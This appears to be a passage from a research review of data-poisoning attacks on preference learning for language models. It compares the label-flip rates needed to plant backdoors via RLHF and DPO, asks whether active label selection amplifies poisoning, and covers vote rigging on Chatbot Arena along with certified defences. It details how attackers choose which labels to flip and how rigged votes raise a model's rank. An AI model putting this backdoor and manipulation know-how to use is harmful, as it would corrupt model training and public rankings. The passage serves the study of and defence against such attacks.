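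A large poisoned share can have a small effect. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* tested DPO on data in which 10% of the pairs rewarded a negative opinion of AI in answers to prompts about AI. After one pass through the data, Pythia-2.8B expressed such opinions on 30% of new AI prompts and Qwen2.5-7B on 7%, up from 1% in both. In Fu and colleagues' earlier test, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned Starbucks about 78% of the time with 3% poison. Expressing a stance whenever a topic comes up may be harder to learn than inserting a name after a fixed phrase. The BenchDoor test ran each configuration only once, so chance could explain part of the gap between Pythia and Qwen.

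Both studies vary the share of poisoned pairs in a dataset of fixed size, so their results don't show whether the share or the number matters. Theory suggests that the share matters for at least some attacks. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) analyses poisoning from the attacker's side to identify the settings that resist it best. If the number of poisoned pairs needed also grows linearly with dataset size for chatbots, as it does in Nika and colleagues' analysis, an attack that takes 3% of the data would need 30,000 poisoned pairs in a dataset of a million.

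### From the reward model to the policy

Rando and Tramèr (2023) found the largest loss of effect between a reward model and a policy. False labels on 0.5% of their dataset, about 212 pairs, corrupted the reward model, but the policy's backdoor needed about 5%, or some 2,100 pairs. The pattern was the same for policies with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

A difference between the two tests helps explain the tenfold gap. In the test of the reward model, both responses already exist and the model only has to score the harmful one higher. In reinforcement learning, the policy has to write a harmful response before the reward model can reward it, so the attack has few chances to work if the policy seldom writes one. Rando and Tramèr reused the prompts from the preference data in this phase, so at a share of 0.5% only one prompt in 200 contained the trigger. Raising the share made the reward model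 more confident in its error and also gave the policy more triggered prompts on which to learn that harmful responses were rewarded.

Rando and Tramèr did not vary these two effects separately, but they did run reinforcement learning for two passes instead of one with 3% of prompts poisoned. The backdoor then appeared, but it was weaker than with 5% and one pass. They take this as a sign that the share of poisoned prompts matters more than the number of times the policy sees them. If an active learner collects more triggered prompts and the developer reuses them for reinforcement learning, the extra exposure would help the attacker in both phases.

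DPO has no separate reward model, but the BenchDoor test found a similar gap. After training, Pythia-2.8B gave the response with the negative opinion a higher probability than the other response in 98.7% of the poisoned pairs, and Qwen2.5-7B did so in 99.6%, yet they expressed the opinion on only 30% and 7% of new prompts, respectively. DPO trains a model to rank one response above another, and a model can do this while both responses remain unlikely. However, the ranking test used pairs from the training data and the behaviour test used new prompts, so some of the gap may be an ordinary failure to generalise.

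Wu and colleagues found a much smaller loss. They flipped harmlessness labels in a dataset of 30,000 pairs to promote one chosen response. With 0.3% of the labels flipped, or about 90, the attack on a LLaMA-7B reward model succeeded completely. After reinforcement learning, the policy chose the attacker's response 93% of the time with 1% of the labels flipped and 99% with 5%, compared with less than 1% without the attack. This attack required far less generalisation than a backdoor that has to work on any prompt. The dataset also contained many identical responses, so a few flips could cover most of the comparisons that involved the target. The policy test used a randomly chosen target, whereas the reward-model test used the response the clean model scored lowest, which should be harder to promote.

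Reward-model shift can therefore overstate policy harm by an amount that depends on the attacker's goal, so a developer cannot correct for it with a fixed discount. The dose needed to harm the policy can be ten times the dose needed to shift the reward model, or nearly the same. An experiment that measured only the reward model would have judged both attacks effective at doses below 1%, which is far too low for one of them.

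### Chosen flips against random flips

*Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that some pairs are more dangerous to flip than others. The experiments used the same 42,537 pairs of harmlessness data as Rando and Tramèr, and likewise planted a backdoor by adding a trigger to some prompts and flipping their labels. One attacker flipped random pairs. Another ranked all the pairs by the implicit reward gap of a model trained on clean data and flipped those at the top, the pairs on which the clean model is most confident of the honest answer.

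The results below are for Llama 2 7B after five passes through the data. GPT-4 rated the harm in the model's answers to triggered prompts on a scale of 1 to 5. The reward gap is the difference between the rewards that a reward model trained on clean data assigned to answers with and without the trigger.

| Share flipped | Number of flips | Harm rating, random | Harm rating, chosen | Reward gap, random | Reward gap, chosen |
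|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 43 | 2.30 | 2.28 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| 0.5% | 213 | 2.26 | 3.42 | 0.08 | 2.46 |
| 1% | 425 | 2.20 | 3.46 | 0.36 | 2.95 |
| 4% | 1,701 | 3.43 | 4.24 | 3.02 | 5.55 |
| 5% | 2,127 | 2.93 | 4.32 | 4.26 | 5.80 |

According to GPT-4's ratings, 213 chosen flips did as much harm as 1,701 random ones, a dose ratio of 8. Measured by the reward gap, it took 425 chosen flips to match the same 1,701, a ratio of 4. These estimates are coarse because the experiment tested only five doses. The random attack also received a lower harm rating at 5% than at 4%, which suggests that chance moved the ratings by about half a point.

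The ratio of harm at a fixed dose varies much more. At 0.5%, random flips had no visible effect, so the ratio is not meaningful. At 4%, chosen flips raised the rating by 1.9 points from an assumed no-attack level of 2.3, and random flips raised it by 1.1, a ratio of 1.7. The choice of pairs made no difference with 43 flips, and very little with 213 flips after only two passes through the data.

Pathmanathan and colleagues conclude that DPO is more vulnerable than reinforcement learning because their attack needed to poison only 0.5% of the data, compared with 4% or more in earlier work on reinforcement learning. But the two results differ in both the training algorithm and the choice of pairs to poison. With random flips, their DPO models also needed about 4%, so the table is evidence that the choice of pairs lowered the rate.

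The advantage of selected flips over random ones shrank without a trigger. On Mistral 7B, flipping the top 25% of pairs had about the same effect as flipping a random 50%, a dose ratio of 2. The random arm is an unusual baseline, though, because flipping half the labels at random leaves no information about which answer is better. Flipping the top 25% therefore did about as much damage as randomizing every label, while leaving three quarters of the labels intact.

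Rando and Tramèr tried nearly the same thing two years earlier and found no clear benefit. They flipped the pairs with the largest harmlessness gap according to a clean reward model, then measured the poisoned reward model's accuracy on triggered pairs, where lower accuracy means a more successful attack.

| Share flipped | Accuracy after random flips | Accuracy after chosen flips |
|---|---|---|
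| None | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 42.5% | 49.1% |
| 1% | 42.3% | 43.7% |
| 3% | 38.2% | 29.0% |
| 4% | 30.4% | 29.1% |
| 5% | 28.2% | 28.1% |

When 0.5% of the data was poisoned, random flips did more harm than chosen flips. At 3%, the chosen flips did as much harm as a random attack on about 4.6% of the data, with roughly 700 fewer flips. From 4% upwards, both attacks had nearly reached the floor.

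Both teams used the same dataset and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, so their results probably differ because of the training method, the ranking or the outcome measured. In the linear calculation, the predicted gap has no effect on how hard a flip pushes the weights. Flips of wide-gap pairs tend to have more effect only because responses that score very differently usually also have more different features. The size of the advantage depends on how closely the score gap tracks the feature difference. That relationship could easily vary between a reward model and a DPO policy, which suggests why the effect of a wide gap might be unreliable.

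Rando and Tramèr also tried flipping only pairs about one harmful subject, murder. At 0.5% this lowered the reward model's accuracy less than random flips did, to 54.4%, but at 1% it lowered it more, to 36.3%. In the full pipeline the narrow attack succeeded with 3% of the data instead of 5%, or about 850 fewer flips. It worked well on prompts about murder but generalised poorly to other subjects.

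Wu and colleagues compared several ways of choosing which labels to flip at equal budgets and found that the choice can matter a lot. In simulated robot control, one gradient-based method had almost no success, while another, on the same data, succeeded more than 60% of the time on the Hopper task with 5% of the labels flipped. In a test on product reviews, the best method succeeded 60% to 70% of the time with 1% of the labels flipped and 100% of the time with 5%. With a linear reward model instead of a neural one, the attacker had to flip 10% to reach 100%.

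Theory also implies that potency varies from pair to pair. The cost-minimised attack described earlier can discard some flips as redundant, and Yang and colleagues look for a set of flips whose effects add up to a required total. In both cases, a flip's value depends on the other flips in the set, so there is no fixed list of dangerous pairs, even for one model and one goal.

### Whether an active selector would pick the same pairs

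A selector that favours the pairs whose flips do the most harm would probably amplify an attack, but the size of the effect depends on who is lying. Suppose that flipping any of the 213 top-ranked pairs in Pathmanathan and colleagues' data does eight times as much harm as flipping any other pair, and that harms add up. If a learner requests 2,127 labels, 5% of the pool, random selection would include about 11 of the 213. The worst possible active learner would include all of them, but they would still be only a tenth of its requests.

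An annotator who lies on 1% of all questions, without choosing which ones, would then do 1.6 times as much harm to the active learner as to the random one. An attacker who sees every question and chooses 106 to answer falsely would do 4.6 times as much, because the random learner asks about only 11 dangerous pairs, while the active learner asks about more than enough to use all 106 false answers. Amplification is therefore much less than eightfold even when the selector and the attacker favor exactly the same pairs.

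None of these papers measures how far the rankings agree, but some of their results are relevant. Pathmanathan and colleagues' most potent flips are on the pairs where the clean model is most certain, which predictive entropy ranks last. If their finding is general, a learner that seeks near-ties would avoid the most dangerous pairs, as Mendez's image experiments and the linear example also suggest. A rule that prefers large predicted gaps, like Muldrew and colleagues' rule, would tend to select those pairs.

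That agreement could be loose in practice, because the attacker's ranking came from a model trained on all the clean labels, while an active learner ranks pairs using only what it has learned so far. Rankings also differ between models. Among the top 0.5% of pairs, the lists for Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B had 22% in common, or about 47 pairs, compared with one expected by chance. The list for Llama 2 7B had almost nothing in common with either. An early version of a learner may differ less from its final version than Llama differs from Mistral, but nobody has checked.

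Pathmanathan and colleagues also tested rankings closer to those of gradient-based selectors. Flipping the pairs whose gradients pointed most strongly in the average direction did more harm than random flipping but less than choosing pairs by the reward gap. Spreading the flips over different kinds of prompts did not help the attacker. ActiveDPO also uses gradients, but it selects pairs in directions that earlier labels have not covered, so these results do not show whether it would find dangerous pairs.

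The attacker's goal also matters. If the attacker wants harmful answers, ranking by confidence suits the goal, because the pairs with the widest harmlessness gap are the clearest examples of the behaviour to reverse. An attacker promoting one response needs pairs that involve similar responses, and Wu and colleagues' simpler attacks rank pairs by that similarity. An acquisition function has no information about the target, so it would favour those pairs only by coincidence. Even among Wu and colleagues' methods, no ranking was best everywhere. Of the three simple rankings, plain distance between the inputs was the best on the video game Qbert and the worst on Breakout.

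Wu and colleagues attribute the extreme vulnerability of their language-model data to the many pairs with identical or similar responses, nearly all of which an attacker can flip. A selector that avoids pairs resembling earlier ones would request labels for only a few pairs in each group of near-duplicates. The attacker would have fewer labels to corrupt, but would also need fewer to control all of the learner's information about the target. Which effect is larger depends on whether the attacker labels the few pairs that are selected.

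An attacker may also prefer weaker flips that are harder to notice. In another of Fu and colleagues' tests, the attacker flipped 5% of the labels to make triggered answers worse in one respect, such as helpfulness or honesty, and favoured pairs of similar overall quality. The attack lowered helpfulness by 21 to 58 points out of 100 in all 22 models, but honesty never fell by more than 12. The test did not include random flips for comparison, so it is unknown how much favouring these pairs weakened the attack. An attacker who favours such pairs would benefit from a learner that looks for close questions.

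## Active selection for language models without an attacker

Several studies compare active and random selection on language models, but they use only honest labels, so they cannot give an amplification factor. They can show whether an active learner's choices differ from random ones in a way that matters, and whether a developer benefits from active selection. Their findings conflict, mostly because the studies were set up differently.

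### A test in which random selection held its own

Oh and colleagues ran the most direct test. They fine-tuned four models of up to 7 billion parameters on good examples and then trained them with online DPO, in which a judge compares responses written by the current version of the model. The tasks were harmlessness, helpfulness and general instruction following. The judges were three reward models of varying quality and three versions of GPT-5. The active arm used Muldrew and colleagues' rule, which keeps the prompts with the highest entropy and then labels the pairs with the widest gap in implicit reward.

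The paper calls the gains in win rate negligible, which overstates how well active selection did. The win rate is how often the judge prefers the trained model's answer to that of the model before DPO. The appendix reports it for 27 combinations of task, judge and model, each averaged over three random seeds, and random selection had the higher average in 17 of them, including all six with a GPT-5 judge. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, for example, Qwen3-1.7B reached a win rate of 85% on harmlessness under random selection and 66% under active selection, and results varied by only about one point across seeds. Each round of active selection also took 20 times as long as a round of random selection.

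Oh and colleagues also measured general capability by average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. Some training runs ruined the model. When Gemma-2B trained on harmlessness with Beaver, a reward model specialised in safety, its average answer shrank from 206 characters to zero by step 500, while its win rate rose above 70%. Presumably Beaver scored empty answers as safe.

The paper is inconsistent on whether active selection prevents such collapses. According to the abstract, it does not, but the discussion cites Gemma-2B on harmlessness. There the random arm lost 9.6 points of accuracy with Beaver and 12.4 with DeBERTa, a weaker reward model, while the active arm changed by less than half a point. Across all 27 combinations, average accuracy fell by more than nine points in six combinations under random selection and three under active selection. The standard deviations in these cases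 range from 14 to 19 points, which suggests that usually one seed in three collapsed and the others were fine. There are too few collapses to show that either selection rule is safer.

A poisoning experiment on this pipeline would have the same problem. If one clean run in the random arm happens to collapse, the excess harm in that arm will look small or even negative, and active selection will seem to amplify the poisoning when it does not.

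### Why ActiveDPO found gains

Lin and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. Their gradient-based method earned higher average rewards than random selection with all three models, on both summaries of Reddit posts and long answers to questions. They show the size of the gains only in charts. The two studies, and a third described in the next part, differ in almost every respect that could matter.

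| | Oh and colleagues | Lin and colleagues | Melikidze and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | Responses from the current model | 3,000 pairs per round from the current model | Responses from 30 different models |
| Selection rule | High-entropy prompts, then widest reward gaps | Gradients unlike those of earlier pairs | Five active rules |
| Model trained | Llama, Qwen and Gemma, 1.7 to 7 billion parameters | Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B, Qwen3-4B | Tulu 3 8B |
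| Labeller | Reward models or GPT-5 | Reward model trained on human choices | Language model that scores each response |
| Labels | 10,000 or 40,000 per run | 50 per round | One per prompt: 60,000 in the main experiment, up to 272,000 in others |

The acquisition function explains part of the disagreement. Lin and colleagues tested Muldrew and colleagues' rule, and it did well on Gemma-2B but worse than random selection on Llama-2-7B. Both papers' results therefore show that this rule is unreliable. Lin and colleagues suggest that when the model predicts a wide gap, it is often wrong in early rounds, so a label corrects it, but usually right later, so a label adds little.

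The label budget probably matters too. Oh and colleagues do not state a total, but their 625 steps of 64 pairs would use 40,000 labels if every step used new pairs, or 10,000 if each pair were used in four steps. At 50 labels per round, Lin and colleagues' learner would need 200 rounds to reach the smaller figure. Their gains may come from an early phase of labeling that Oh and colleagues' experiment passed through quickly. Lin and colleagues also expect selection methods to perform more alike on larger models and on very noisy data, and in one of their charts ActiveDPO finishes level with the others.

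Lin and colleagues measured success on 100 prompts with the same reward model that had supplied the labels, and they did not test capability separately. Gemma-2B's empty answers show that a model can score well with its judge while losing its abilities. A higher reward than random selection is still an improvement by that measure, but it may not reflect better quality.

An average can also miss the benefit that theory predicts. *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Lin and colleagues, 2025) judges a learner by its worst result over all possible prompts. It cites a theorem by Das and colleagues in which choosing prompts uniformly at random leaves a worst-case gap that does not shrink to zero. An active learner could therefore improve on rare prompts while barely changing the average win rate. A narrowly targeted attack would also have its effect on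 rare prompts, so a test of poisoning needs to measure them separately.

### A wider pool and a different result

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) offers the strongest evidence that selection can help. For each prompt, 30 open-weight models wrote a response, an ensemble of reward models estimated the quality of each response, and a selection rule picked two for labelling. Every prompt received one label under every rule. Melikidze and colleagues then trained a new reward model and a DPO policy on each resulting dataset, always from the same starting model. The table shows the improvement over that starting model, on a scale from 0 to 1. They treat differences below 0.008 for policies and 0.02 for reward models as noise.

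| Rule | What it selects | Policy gain, average of four benchmarks | Reward-model gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax | The most uncertain comparison | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two responses that may be the best | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | Two strong responses | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| DRTS | One likely best and one likely worst | 0.127 | 0.312 |
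| DeltaUCB | The widest plausible gap in quality | 0.120 | 0.339 |

Three of the five active rules produced worse policies than random selection. The other two, which Melikidze and colleagues introduced, look for large differences in quality and gained more than two and a half times as much as random selection. With these two rules, 5,000 to 10,000 labels gave better policies than 60,000 labels on random pairs. Melikidze and colleagues say this is because a comparison between a strong and a weak answer is less noisy than one between two strong answers.

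InfoMax's reward model was as good as the one trained on random pairs, within the noise, but its policy gained only a third as much as the random-pair policy. A developer who checked only the reward model would have missed this difference between the two selection rules.

Oh and colleagues' active arm also favored wide reward gaps, yet it did not beat random selection. The most likely reason is the candidate pool. When one model writes all the candidates, even the widest gap among them may be narrow, whereas responses from 30 models of different sizes and ages contain obvious contrasts. The two studies also estimate the gap differently: one uses the policy's own implicit reward, and the other uses a separate ensemble. Nobody has changed the pool while holding the selection rule fixed, so the pool explanation remains a guess.

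The tenfold saving that Asghari and colleagues report does not measure the effect of selection alone, because it is not relative to the proper control, a version of their method that queries two of the sixteen responses at random. The paper's thousandfold gain at a million labels is an extrapolation.

### What this implies for amplification

If the score that ranks pairs is close to noise, the selected pairs are close to a random sample, and the amplification factor should be close to 1. For example, *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) used an ensemble to select human comparisons of summaries and found no significant improvement from active learning, probably because the ensemble's uncertainty estimates were poor.

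But a score that is useless for learning can still favour certain pairs. Lin and colleagues rescaled their gradients because the raw score depended on response length, though the paper is inconsistent about whether it favoured short or long responses. The correction improved results on one dataset and made little difference on the other. Without it, an attacker who could write responses of the favoured length would get more of them labelled.

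Equal performance is therefore poor evidence that two sets of pairs are alike. Two arms could reach the same average win rate even if the active learner asked about a dishonest seller's product ten times as often, as in the earlier example. Counting the pairs that both arms selected would not settle whether the sets are alike either, because Lin and colleagues' learner takes 50 pairs out of 3,000, and two random draws of that size share less than one pair on average. It is better to compare the make-up of each set, such as its topics, response lengths and quality gaps. Melikidze and colleagues compared their datasets this way and found that the quality of the losing response differed sharply between selection rules.

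When active selection changes which pairs are labeled but doesn't improve the model, any amplification of poisoning is a harm with no benefit in return. Muldrew and colleagues' rule, as Oh and colleagues applied it, seems to be an example. It selects pairs with wide gaps, which were the riskier choice in both the linear calculation and Pathmanathan and colleagues' experiments, and it brought no reliable gain. A developer in that position can switch to random selection without making the model worse.

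DRTS and DeltaUCB pose a harder choice because they have a real benefit but also tend to select pairs with wide gaps, where nearly every dishonest answer changes the label. Using fewer labels adds to the danger if the attacker has a fixed number of flips, because those flips make up a share of the data six to twelve times larger when 5,000 to 10,000 labels replace 60,000.

Wide gaps also make false labels easier to catch. If a developer has a pair labelled twice, a second, honest judge will contradict a false label on a gap of 3 about 95% of the time and an honest label about 9% of the time. At a tie, the second judge will contradict either label half the time, so a disagreement doesn't help identify who lied. A developer who uses these rules and saves five sixths of the labelling budget could spend part of the saving on second labels. Melikidze and colleagues' pipeline, whose code is public,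 would be a good place to test whether that would cancel the extra potency.

### The missing combination

The table below shows which parts of the comparison each main experiment covers. It includes one poisoning study not discussed earlier, *Best-of-Venom* (2024), which added poisoned pairs to preference data and trained reward models on the data. The study then used those models to train policies by best-of-N, in which the reward model picks the best of several answers for the policy to learn from. Attacks that affected the reward model more also affected the policy more, and this link grew stronger with more rounds of training. Below a certain strength, every attack on the policy failed.

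"Fixed data" means the experimenters trained on a whole dataset, or a fixed part of it, without selecting pairs. This is close to a random arm, but there is no active arm to compare it with.

| Study | Random arm | Active arm | Malicious labels | Language model | Reward-model outcome | Policy outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melikidze and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Oh and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
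| Lin and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lee and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No, random mistakes | No | No | Yes, robots |
| Uy | Yes | Yes | No, honest errors | No | No | No |
| Zhi and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No, planted images with correct labels | No | No | No |
| Mendez | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
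| Wu and colleagues | Fixed data | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rando and Tramèr | Fixed data | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Best-of-Venom* | Fixed data | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fu and colleagues | Fixed data | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Fixed data | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* | Fixed data | No | Yes | Yes | Implicit reward only | Yes |

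No study in the table has every element, and the four closest each lack one. Melikidze and colleagues have no malicious labels, while Wu and colleagues, Rando and Tramèr, and *Best-of-Venom* have no active learner.

Five differently worded searches of arXiv found no study that fills every column. The newest results dated from October 2026. The searches did not cover the wider web or the news, and they would have missed a study that uses unfamiliar terms or that a company has not published. Direct comparisons are very scarce, if any exist.

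Part of the reason is how researchers have divided the field. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* sorts earlier defences into those for online learners facing an attacker and those for fixed datasets with random noise or a shift in the data. It addresses the gap it sees between them, fixed datasets facing an attacker. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* notes that most work on poisoning concerns supervised learning, although it argues that the most realistic threat is arguably an annotator who can change only the preference label. In 2024, Di and colleagues found little research on adversarial feedback even for dueling bandits, the framework behind many of the selection rules.

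Melikidze and colleagues call work on active selection fragmented because most studies look at either the reward model or the policy, and often at a single family of models. This work also tends to treat bad annotators as inexpert rather than malicious. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey from a statistical viewpoint, describes methods that choose the annotator along with the question and favour annotators whose expertise seems most useful. Someone who answers well on most subjects but lies about one could be rated an expert under such a method, and so receive more questions.

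The experiments are also awkward to run. Yang and colleagues point out that false preferences affect a policy less directly and less predictably than false numerical rewards do. Each arm needs clean and poisoned runs with several seeds, and in Oh and colleagues' tests, active selection made each round 20 times slower.

Cost cannot be the whole explanation, though, because a test limited to reward models could be small. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped between 0% and 50% of the labels in a public preference dataset and trained two reward models, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. Swapping 16% of the labels halved the smaller model's average reward margin, and swapping 33% halved the larger model's. The experiment used three to five seeds per setting and also tried targeted swaps at a rate of 30%. The same experiment with an added arm that selects its own pairs would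 give a first measurement of amplification in a language reward model.

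## Corrupted votes in public model comparisons

Public chatbot leaderboards collect the same kind of label as preference learning, from anyone who visits a website. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe the best-known one, which they run. A visitor types any prompt, two models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The models' names appear only after the vote. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users.

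The operators rank the chatbots by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the votes. This model resembles a reward model, but gives each chatbot a single score regardless of the prompt. The linear calculation of a flipped vote's effect therefore applies almost unchanged, with one feature per chatbot.

### A rule that favours pairs with few votes

The operators also choose which two models each visitor sees. In the active rule that Chiang and colleagues describe, the probability of drawing a pair is proportional to

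√(v/n) − √(v/(n + 1)),

where n is the number of votes the pair already has and v is the estimated variance of its result. The formula gives the amount by which one more vote would narrow the pair's confidence interval. If two pairs have the same variance, a pair with 100 votes is about eight times as likely to come up as a pair with 400.

Active sampling changes exposure, the number of corrupted votes that reach the data. The effect is largest for new models. Suppose 129 established models have 400 votes on every pair, and a new model has 100 votes against each of them. The new model would appear in 1.5% of comparisons under uniform sampling and 11% under the active rule. A developer trying to rig votes for it would therefore encounter it about seven times as often, while it has the fewest honest votes.

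The fitting procedure offsets this. Chiang and colleagues divide each vote's weight by the probability with which the rule drew its pair, so a pair drawn eight times as often yields eight times as many false votes, each with an eighth of the weight. If an attacker votes in every battle the site offers, the expected push on the scores is the same under either sampling rule, and the amplification factor should be close to 1. An attacker who can cast only a limited number of votes but can skip battles without penalty would do best to wait for rarely drawn pairs, where each vote has a large weight.

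The reward-model and DPO losses given earlier have no such weights. A developer could not always add them, because a rule that takes only the highest-scoring pairs gives all others zero probability of selection, and weighting cannot correct for pairs that are never selected.

The active rule may also make false votes harder to catch, because it favors pairs with few earlier votes. To flag suspicious users, Chiang and colleagues compare each vote with earlier votes on the same pair and calculate a p-value, which can't be lower than 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of earlier votes. On a pair with three earlier votes, the p-value is therefore at least 0.25, however unusual the new vote is.

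### Rigging votes in a simulated Arena

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, avoided contaminating the real site by simulating an attack on its public records, about 1.7 million votes on 129 models. They treated 90% of the votes as history and kept the rest to represent other users voting during the attack. The attacker wants to raise one target model's rank and handles each new battle in two steps:

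1. Identify the two anonymous models from their answers. A text classifier trained on answers from 25 models named the right one about 79% of the time.
2. Choose a vote. The simplest strategy votes for the target whenever it appears and otherwise abstains. The "omnipresent" strategy votes in nearly every battle. It tries out a win for either side, a tie and an abstention, and picks whichever most improves the target's score relative to the model ranked just above it.

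The omnipresent strategy works because the scores depend on one another. If the target has often beaten model B, false votes for B against other models raise B's score, which makes the target's earlier wins over B count for more.

In the main test, the attacker knows every model's identity, no one else votes, and the simulation draws models uniformly. The targets start at an average rank of 92. Each model appears in 2 of every 129 battles on average, and the table uses this rate to calculate the expected number of battles that include the target.

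| New battles | Share of historical votes | Battles with the target | Ranks gained, voting only for the target | Ranks gained, omnipresent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.3% | 78 | 1 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 0.7% | 155 | 3 | 6 |
| 20,000 | 1.3% | 310 | 5 | 10 |
| 50,000 | 3.3% | 775 | 13 | 22 |

The omnipresent strategy gains more ranks from the same number of battles, but it uses far more false votes. With 20,000 battles, the simple strategy casts about 310 false votes and gains five ranks, or roughly 60 votes per rank. The omnipresent strategy casts up to 20,000 and gains ten ranks, or up to 2,000 votes per rank. A false vote has much more effect when the target model is in the battle, and most battles don't include it. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Certified Corruption Budgets*, cite a similar result from a different simulation, by Huang and colleagues, in which 381 rigged votes moved a low-ranked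 model up four places, or about 95 votes per rank.

A small rise in score can move a model up several places where scores are close, but none where the gap is wide. Min and colleagues also tested 22 other models, most of which started at higher ranks, and the omnipresent strategy raised them by only about two places on average. Llama-3.1-8B stayed in 40th place under every strategy.

### When the target appears less often

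Min and colleagues also tested what happens if the site shows the target less often than uniform sampling would. The results below appear to come from the same 20,000 battles.

| Target's sampling probability, relative to uniform | Battles with the target | Ranks gained, voting only for the target | Ranks gained, omnipresent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 279 | 5 | 9 |
| 70% | 217 | 3 | 8 |
| 50% | 155 | 3 | 8 |
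| 30% | 93 | 1 | 6 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The simple strategy's gain depends almost entirely on how many of the attacker's battles include the target. Halving either the target's probability of appearing or the number of battles leaves the attacker with about 155 useful votes and a gain of three ranks. The omnipresent attacker still gains five ranks when the target never appears, but needs about 4,000 votes per rank.

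A selection rule can therefore deny an attacker the particular pairs they need, but it protects much less against an attacker who can benefit from any pair.

Min and colleagues tested only reductions in the target's sampling probability. The active rule would raise that probability for a new model, so they left out the more worrying half of the range. Their fit also weights every vote equally, so the test shows how sampling affects exposure without the correction that Chiang and colleagues describe, which would give more weight to each vote on a rarely shown target.

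One of their defences could also interact with active selection. It discards a vote if the historical scores gave the loser a chance of winning above a set threshold. With the threshold at 70%, it cut the omnipresent strategy's gain from about ten ranks to six. The filter can act only on lopsided pairs, because neither model in a close pair has a 70% chance of winning. Before the site adopted the active rule, it concentrated votes on models of similar strength, where this filter would remove nothing.

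### How many corrupted votes a claim can tolerate

Khosravi and Huo take a claim that one model is better than another and calculate how many corrupted votes the claim can withstand. They use 1,799,991 Arena votes cast between April 2023 and August 2024, almost certainly from the same public file that Min and colleagues used. Their certificate is a number B published with the claim. With 95% probability, at every moment, either the claim is correct or someone has corrupted more than B of the votes on that pair.

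The method tracks a hypothetical gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets on the leading model in every battle. With a bet of size λ, a win multiplies the money by 1 + λ/2, a loss multiplies it by 1 − λ/2, and a tie leaves it unchanged. If the leader is not really better, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. A total well above 20 is therefore evidence that the leader is better, and the excess shows how much vote corruption the result could withstand.

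With a bet of 0.1 and a fortune whose natural logarithm is 6, the surplus over the threshold of 20, whose logarithm is 3.0, is 3.0. A forged win adds at most log(1.05) = 0.049, so the claim still holds after 61 forged votes. Flipping a vote replaces a loss with a win and adds log(1.05/0.95) = 0.100, so the claim holds after only 30 flips. In the linear reward model, flipping a label near a tie also moves the weights twice as far as adding a false one. Khosravi and Huo run 14 such gamblers with different bets and combine the results.

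The last 120 days of data contain 5,868 battles between GPT-4o (the May 2024 version) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The guarantee that GPT-4o ranks higher holds with up to 53 forged votes (0.90% of the battles) or 26 flipped votes (0.44%). Beyond these limits the guarantee no longer holds, but the ranking would not necessarily reverse.

The number of forged votes a claim can tolerate depends mainly on how far apart the models are. Llama-3-70B won clearly over Llama-3-8B, and with 14,858 votes that claim tolerates 2,056 forged votes, or 14%. GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus were so close that 6,470 votes supported no certificate. For a given gap, the tolerance grows roughly in proportion to the votes on the pair. An active rule that sends twice as many voters to a pair therefore about doubles the tolerance, but an attacker who casts a fixed share of all votes will also cast twice as many on that pair.

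When the operators certify every pair at once, the claim about GPT-4o and Claude no longer tolerates any forged votes, because the standard of proof is higher, not because votes are easier to rig. The 129 models form 16,512 ordered pairs. If each claim had its own 5% chance of error, some false claims would almost certainly be certified. Keeping the chance of any false claim at 5% raises the threshold from 20 units to about 20 × 16,512, or 330,000, which adds 9.7 to the logarithm the gambler must reach. At a bet of 0.1, the surplus of 53 forged votes is worth only about 2.6, so the claim fails even if every vote is honest. GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo are better separated, and the tolerance for that claim falls from 345 forged votes to 225. Only 613 of the 16,512 claims pass, and most of the others concern models that never met during those 120 days.

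Ordinary confidence intervals give no such protection. Khosravi and Huo resampled the votes for three closely matched pairs and had an attacker promote the slightly weaker model. In every replay with 100 of about 6,000 votes flipped, recomputing the usual 95% interval as votes arrived led to the false conclusion that the weaker model was better.

A far smaller number can change the order of the scores if the attacker picks the votes with hindsight. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) searched 57,477 Arena votes for the most influential ones. Flipping three of them changed the top model, as did deleting five or adding nine. Changing up to 30 votes at random barely affected the overall ranking. They used essentially the same formula as the linear calculation, so the gap between chosen and random flips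 is a real-data example of unequal potency. But an attacker voting on a live site cannot search through everyone's votes and change the three most influential. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also rebuilt the Arena's active rule to compare how quickly different methods reduce uncertainty, but they did not test whether votes collected under that rule are easier to rig.

### What the operators could release

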